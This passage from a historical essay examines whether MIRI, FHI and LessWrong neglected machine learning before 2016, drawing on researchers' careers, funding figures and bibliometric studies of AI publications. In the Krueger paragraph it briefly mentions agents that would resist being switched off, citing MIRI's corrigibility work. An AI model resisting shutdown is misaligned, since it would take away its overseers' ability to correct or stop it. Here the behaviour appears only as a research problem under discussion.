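He had a chance to influence MIRI directly. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that in 2013 he, Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, a machine learning researcher who later co-founded Anthropic, met MIRI to discuss its strategy. MIRI was willing to publish the conversation, but there is no sign that the meeting led it to do more machine learning. The following spring MIRI hired Fallenstein and Soares, who both worked mainly on logic and decision theory.

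Steinhardt and Amodei had more effect on a grantmaker, Open Philanthropy. By August 2015 both were its science advisers, and its write-up on AI risk from that month repeats several of their arguments. One is Steinhardt's point that existing methods had made much more progress in helping machines acquire knowledge than in helping them acquire the right goals. On 19 August, Open Philanthropy (2015) also interviewed him about which kinds of computer security research might matter once AI was far more capable. Amodei helped to review the first round of applications for FLI's grants. Open Philanthropy contributed more to those grants than the annual budget of either MIRI or FHI, which it put at about $1 million each. The table has "partly" for Steinhardt on money because advisers don't make the final decision on grants, but hardly any of the others had this sort of influence.

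Legg has the best machine learning credentials on the list. He wrote his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), under Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, and co-founded DeepMind in 2010. He co-wrote its 2015 *Nature* paper on a program that learned to play Atari games. In a 2011 interview with a LessWrong user, he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, slightly ahead of an engineered disease.

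The community's writers often quoted the definition of intelligence that Legg and Hutter had proposed. But Legg held no post at MIRI or FHI, neither institute is known to have changed its plans on his advice before 2016, and DeepMind's research was not part of their output. His example is good evidence that some people who understood machine learning worried about AI, but that is a separate question from how much of MIRI's and FHI's output was about machine learning.

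Hibbard was an independent critic, but MIRI put his papers on its list. His greatest influence was probably as an example of what not to do, because Yudkowsky criticized him in *Magical Categories*. By 2012 he had become more cautious. The exchange brought machine learning into one of the community's standard arguments, but as part of the position that lost.

Cannell was a central figure for a few weeks at most. He meets one test of centrality because his 2015 essay on the brain as a learning machine drew a long discussion, but other writers on LessWrong took little notice of it for years afterwards. He had nothing on MIRI's publication list and no say in its plans.

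Krueger fails every test, but his memoir is useful because he saw the dispute from the other side. He took Geoffrey Hinton's online course on neural networks in late 2012 and decided the same afternoon to join a deep learning group. In 2013 he started a master's degree in Montreal, where Yoshua Bengio was one of his supervisors. In 2014 he wrote a paper with Bengio and others on a new type of neural network for modelling data. Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had hoped experts would have good reasons not to worry about extinction, but found that nobody was really thinking about it.

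In early 2015 Bengio sent his research group an article criticising FLI's open letter on AI. Krueger replied by quoting a passage about agents that would resist being switched off, from the document accompanying the letter. Krueger then quoted MIRI's *Corrigibility*, which says the problem is still unsolved. The thread ran to 66 replies, 21 of them Krueger's and 11 Bengio's. So one of MIRI's mathematical papers reached a leading deep learning laboratory before 2016, because Krueger, a student there, took it seriously. Nothing suggests that MIRI got ideas from the laboratory in the same way.

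### A tolerated periphery or a tiny field

One reading of these careers is that a mathematical core set the direction and a few people with other interests were peripheral. Another is that the core was so small that those few people made up a large part of the field, so it makes little sense to call them peripheral.

The numbers give the second reading some support. MIRI had one full-time technical researcher at the start of 2014 and three at the end (MIRI 2015), when FHI had Armstrong and Dewey. Adding the outsiders Christiano, Steinhardt, Hibbard, Sotala, Evans and Russell brings the total to eleven, but these six all had other work. If each gave a fifth of their time to AI safety, they would have supplied 19 percent of the total effort, and if each gave half, 38 percent. Nobody recorded their hours, so the fractions are guesses, but even 19 percent would be far more than a fringe contribution.

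MIRI's team of three was also stretched. Soares said in June 2015 that the researchers were running workshops, assessing recruits, attending conferences, doing research, writing it up and trying to publish it. Outsiders who could write good papers were therefore valuable to them, which helps explain how a graduate student at Berkeley became one of MIRI's most frequent authors. Soares also said that once the team was growing steadily, MIRI might start a second team with a different approach.

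But MIRI used its outsiders mainly for mathematics. Christiano could have written about trained systems for MIRI but didn't. None of the ten is among the eight visiting researchers MIRI names for 2014, although one of the eight, Ilya Shpitser, was an expert on inferring causes from data, which is close to machine learning. Three of the four full-time researchers MIRI hired in 2015 (Patrick LaVictoire, Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant) came from mathematics. These choices fit the first reading better.

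MIRI's funding fits this too. MIRI received about $1.24 million in contributions in 2014, including about $250,000 from the Thiel Foundation and about $105,000 from Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. Jaan Tallinn and two others provided another $200,000 to match other people's donations. None of the ten could have changed MIRI's course by threatening to stop giving.

In 2015 AI researchers had some say over MIRI's income for the first time, because they reviewed the applications for FLI's grants. FLI supplied $166,943, or 11 percent of MIRI's contributions that year. About three quarters of what FLI promised was for agent foundations, so this didn't push MIRI towards machine learning. The reviewers evidently thought the mathematics worth funding, which gives the defenders some support. Open Philanthropy observed that deep learning was under-represented among the winning projects,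 possibly because some strong applicants withdrew.

The best argument that the field was tiny is how fast it changed. Nine months after Taylor arrived, half of MIRI's researchers were preparing to work on her programme. A large institute with a settled doctrine doesn't usually change that quickly. FHI was changing too, and in December 2015 the Future of Life Institute reported that FHI and a Cambridge centre were recruiting a research fellow in machine learning and the control problem. There are other possible explanations for the speed, since deep learning was attracting far more attention everywhere by then and MIRI had just had its most successful fundraiser.

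The view that the people who worked on machine learning were peripheral fits MIRI better up to the end of 2015, because others made the decisions there. The view that they were central is fairer to FHI, which had no doctrine to defend and had employed Armstrong and Dewey for years. Defenders can easily name such people because anyone who did something different in a field of a dozen is memorable, even if the two institutes' plans would have been the same without them.

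The outsiders became powerful soon afterwards, mostly through other organisations. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., June 2016) set out five research problems on accidents in machine learning systems. Steinhardt and Christiano were two of its six authors, none of whom gave MIRI or FHI as an affiliation. Four of the six were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, according to MIRI's (2016) post about a grant it had received from that funder.

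That year these four advisers reviewed MIRI's recent work for a possible grant, and Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand its agenda. Open Philanthropy asked for recent results partly because Christiano might have been a co-author of the older ones. He had thought about the subject the longest and was generally the most optimistic about MIRI. Even so, the advisers strongly agreed that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year it had considered. It made the grant partly because some of MIRI's staff had started to work on machine learning.

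## Machine learning's share of AI research in the same years

Machine learning made up about 28 percent of AI papers in 2010 and 56 percent in 2017, so it was a large part of the field while MIRI, FHI and LessWrong paid it little attention. Deep learning was a small part of the field before 2012 and came to dominate it only after 2015. Before 2012, leaving out statistical learning altogether was much less common than missing neural networks, which is the mistake critics usually blame the three groups for.

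### How much of AI was machine learning

The best figures come from *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018), which used data from the publisher Elsevier. Elsevier staff chose 797 keywords from AI books, course syllabuses, patents and news articles, then trained a classifier on 1,500 hand-picked papers to remove false matches, such as biology papers on networks of real neurons. That left about 600,000 AI papers. A clustering program grouped keywords that tended to occur in the same papers, and one group was "machine learning and probabilistic reasoning".

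This group doesn't exactly match any of the three counts. It includes work on probabilistic reasoning that doesn't involve learning, and leaves out some neural network papers, which have their own group. A paper can also be in several groups. The wide count is the closest match, because a paper can be included in the group for discussing machine learning without doing any.

None of the studies, including Shoham and colleagues', gives a percentage for 2005. Machine learning's share doubled in the seven years after 2010. If it grew at the same rate between 2005 and 2010, it was about 17 percent in 2005, and if it didn't grow at all, it was 28 percent. The true figure was probably in between.

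| Measure | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning and probabilistic reasoning, among AI papers | 2010 | 28% |
| The same | 2017 | 56% |
| Learning, among papers submitted to a conference on uncertainty in AI | 2015 | 41% |
| Deep learning, among computer science papers on arXiv | before 2012 | 3% |
| The same | from 2012 to about 2018 | 15% |

Other evidence also indicates that machine learning was well established by 2005. *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, *MIT Technology Review*, 2019) tracked the words in every abstract in arXiv's AI section. Words such as "logic", "rule" and "constraint" became much rarer, while "data", "network" and "performance" became more common. Hao places the shift from hand-written rules to machine learning in the late 1990s and early 2000s. But arXiv is a weak source for those years, because 94 percent of its AI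 papers date from after 2012, according to *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger et al., 2022).

Conference papers are better evidence for the earlier period. *The Facets of Artificial Intelligence*, by Martínez-Plumed, Loe and colleagues, sorts papers published from 1997 to 2017 at AAAI and IJCAI, two of the main general AI conferences, into twelve areas. Machine learning was the only area with a clear upward trend, and it rose fastest in the 2010s. Knowledge representation, the study of how to write down facts so that a program can reason with them, declined. The researchers had to leave out the specialist machine learning conferences for lack of keywords, so their figures understate machine learning's share of the whole field.

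Belfiore, Salatino and Osborne (2022) seem to disagree. In *Characterising Research Areas in the field of AI*, they sorted 257,000 papers into themes for successive five-year periods and labelled machine learning as "declining" in 2005 to 2009. But their labels depend on how closely the topics in a theme are linked to one another and to the rest of the field, not on the theme's size. Data mining, which uses many of the same methods to find patterns in large databases, had the highest label in the same years, so researchers may have been doing machine learning under that name.

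### When deep learning took over

Neural networks had been popular before. Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2020), in *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, examined 60 years of abstracts and found that topics changed suddenly around 1990, which they connected to a surge of interest in neural networks. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, sorted 494,311 papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics. The multilayer perceptron, the standard neural network of the time, was the leading topic in the early 1990s and then gradually lost that position.

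No single method replaced it. Zhou and colleagues found that papers became more evenly spread over the 150 topics until about 2012, and then became more concentrated again. In the 2000s, many researchers used support vector machines, which separate two kinds of example by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. *The Top 10 Topics in Machine Learning Revisited* (2017) compares the main topics in 54,000 abstracts from 2007 to 2016 with a top ten that experts drew up in 2007. Support vector machines are the only entry on both lists. Neural networks are only on the later list.

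The turning point came in October 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton's team won the ImageNet contest. Researchers now had enough labelled data and fast enough graphics chips to make the old ideas work. Few people expected it. Pedro Domingos, a machine learning researcher at the University of Washington, told Hao that if someone had predicted in 2011 that deep learning would soon be on front pages, he and his colleagues would have said, "Wow, you're smoking something really strong".

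Papers followed more slowly than the publicity. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) reports that researchers at AAAI and at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, barely used the terms "convolutional neural network" and "recurrent neural network" before 2012 and used them extensively afterwards. But Shoham and colleagues found that the number of neural network papers across AI as a whole grew by only 3 percent a year from 2010 to 2014, or about 13 percent in total. The number then grew by 37 percent a year until 2017, reaching 2.6 times its 2014 level.

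Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018), in *Deep learning, deep change?*, measured deep learning's share directly. They had a program find groups of words that often occur together in arXiv's computer science abstracts, picked out two groups containing terms such as "deep learning", and counted the papers that used enough of those words. The share rose from 3 percent before 2012 to 15 percent afterwards. A stricter version of the test found 1,604 deep learning papers instead of about 15,000, so the level depends heavily on the cutoff. The average publication year of the larger set is 2015.9, so probably more than half of these papers appeared in 2016 or later, and the share for 2013 to 2015 was below 15 percent.

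Journals were even slower to take up deep learning. *A Bibliographic Study on Artificial Intelligence Research* (2023) counts the keywords that authors chose in top AI journals. "Deep learning" appeared 6 times in 2015 and 113 times in 2020, while "support vector machine" fell from 20 to 14. The older term "neural networks" already appeared 38 times in 2015, so some of the growth is a change of name. Belfiore and colleagues found no deep learning theme before 2010. They class it as a niche theme from 2010 to 2014, well developed by a small group but with few links to other work, and as a driving theme only from 2015.

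### Before 2012

Yudkowsky's low opinion of neural networks in 2008 was therefore fairly typical, as Collier conceded. Plenty of people still worked on neural networks, but someone who skipped the subject then was following expert opinion.

That defence doesn't extend to statistical learning. The experts who left out neural networks in 2007 still listed methods for learning from data, such as support vector machines, because these worked better at the time. MIRI's publications included no current learning method.

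The size of the gap depends on which count is used. Interpolating between the 2010 and 2017 figures gives machine learning roughly 31 percent of AI papers in 2011. On the wide count, MIRI's share for 2010 to 2012 was 14 percent, a bit under half the field's share. That was 3 of only 21 articles, and 6 or 7 would have matched the field. FHI published so little on AI before 2011 that a percentage would not be meaningful.

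About 70 percent of AI papers in 2010 were outside the machine learning group, so an individual researcher who never trained a model was in the majority. Neglecting machine learning is harder to excuse in an organisation that tried to foresee where the whole field was going, because it had more reason than a specialist to follow the fastest-growing area.

### From 2013 to 2015

By 2014 machine learning's share of AI research was about 42 to 44 percent, again by interpolation. MIRI's wide share for 2013 to 2015 was 9 percent, about a fifth of the field's share, down from nearly half. Most of that drop came from the rise in the field's share. If MIRI had stayed at its earlier 14 percent, its share would still have fallen to a third of the field's.

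Machine learning had a larger share at FHI, at 22 percent of its AI output on the wide count. That is about half of the field's share in 2014, but the FHI figure covers 2005 to 2015 and is based on seven titles. LessWrong is difficult to compare because most of its posts had nothing to do with AI. But if 40 percent of its posts on AI, decision theory and logic had been about machine learning, the chance of finding none among the 12 in the two sample weeks would have been about 0.2 percent. A few of the 12 could have been about machine learning despite uninformative titles, but probably not 40 percent of them.

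The gap was much smaller for deep learning, because deep learning was a smaller part of the field. Neither MIRI nor FHI published a paper mainly about it in these years. At the 3 to 15 percent of output that Klinger and colleagues found for computer science, MIRI would have had between 2 and 8 such papers out of 53. The share for AI alone may be higher, since deep learning was concentrated there. Even so, MIRI was perhaps 10 or 15 percentage points below the field on deep learning, compared with about 35 points on machine learning in general.

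How late the two institutes were also depends on the measure. Neural network papers began to multiply after 2014. FHI had researchers using standard learning methods in 2015, and MIRI announced its machine learning programme in May 2016, so they were a year or two behind that growth. But statistical learning had been a major part of AI since the early 2000s, and by that measure MIRI was more than a decade late.

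Soares's research guide of November 2014 left out machine learning altogether. This was unusual for an introduction to any kind of AI research, and it needed the special argument that Soares gave for it. Omitting neural networks in particular was still defensible by the standards of the field, which had only begun to adopt them.

### Comparing theorists with theorists

A defender can object that these figures compare the wrong people. The typical AI paper of 2014 described a program and reported how well it worked, but MIRI's researchers were mostly mathematicians and FHI's were mostly philosophers, who would be expected to publish fewer experiments than engineers. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, who also studied a large archive of AI documents, provide some support for this objection. They found no clear trend in topics such as computability and the logic of rational choice, while AI as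 a whole became more empirical.

AAAI's 2014 conference accepted 399 papers, according to Brodley (2014) in *AAAI 2014 Accepted Papers*. The contents list in dblp's *28th AAAI 2014* (2014) has 41 under game theory and 26 under knowledge representation and reasoning, the tracks closest to MIRI's work on decisions and logic. Only two of these 67 papers have titles plainly about learning from data. One uses a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial and error which option gives the best results, to decide how to pay households for cutting their electricity use. The other represents facts as points in a space that a program learns from examples. Four more are about computing or testing strategies for games such as poker, using methods close to learning. By this rough measure, learning accounts for 3 percent of the papers in the two tracks, or 9 percent if those four are included.

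MIRI's record looks ordinary by this comparison. If each of its 37 papers on logic, decisions and ideal learners had a 3 percent chance of being about a current learning method, there would be about a one in three chance that none of them were.

But the test is partly circular, because AAAI had separate tracks for machine learning, and a game theorist who wrote a paper on learning would probably have submitted it to one of those. Avrim Blum and Michael Kearns, who both had papers in the game theory track, are well known for their work on learning theory. The tracks show that papers on game theory were seldom about learning, but they don't show that the people who wrote them ignored it.

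The Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) conference is a stricter comparison because its researchers had similar interests to MIRI's. They work on probability, causation and decisions, often with a good deal of mathematics. UAI's *Submission Stats* (2015) lists learning as the main subject of 120 out of 291 submissions, or 41 percent, and of 39 out of 99 accepted papers. No other subject had more than 51 submissions. At the same rate as UAI's submissions, about 15 of MIRI's 37 technical papers would have been on learning. MIRI had 6, all about ideal agents.

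Theorists' interest in machine learning therefore depended on what they studied. Those who worked on reasoning under uncertainty mostly needed it, while those who worked on logic and games could often do without it. MIRI was interested in both areas, so the defence explains part of the gap for its papers on logic but much less of the gap for its research on how an intelligent machine should form beliefs about the world.

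A fairer comparison would follow people instead of conference tracks. It could apply the three counts to everything published from 2013 to 2015 by people who wrote the AAAI papers on game theory and knowledge representation, plus a sample from UAI. MIRI's authors would have to be counted the same way, which would help them a little by including work such as Christiano's 2014 paper on online learning. For FHI, the right comparison group would be philosophers and social scientists who wrote about AI in the same years, perhaps in the journal *Minds and Machines*. Nobody seems to have counted their work, but many of them probably wrote even less about machine learning than FHI did.
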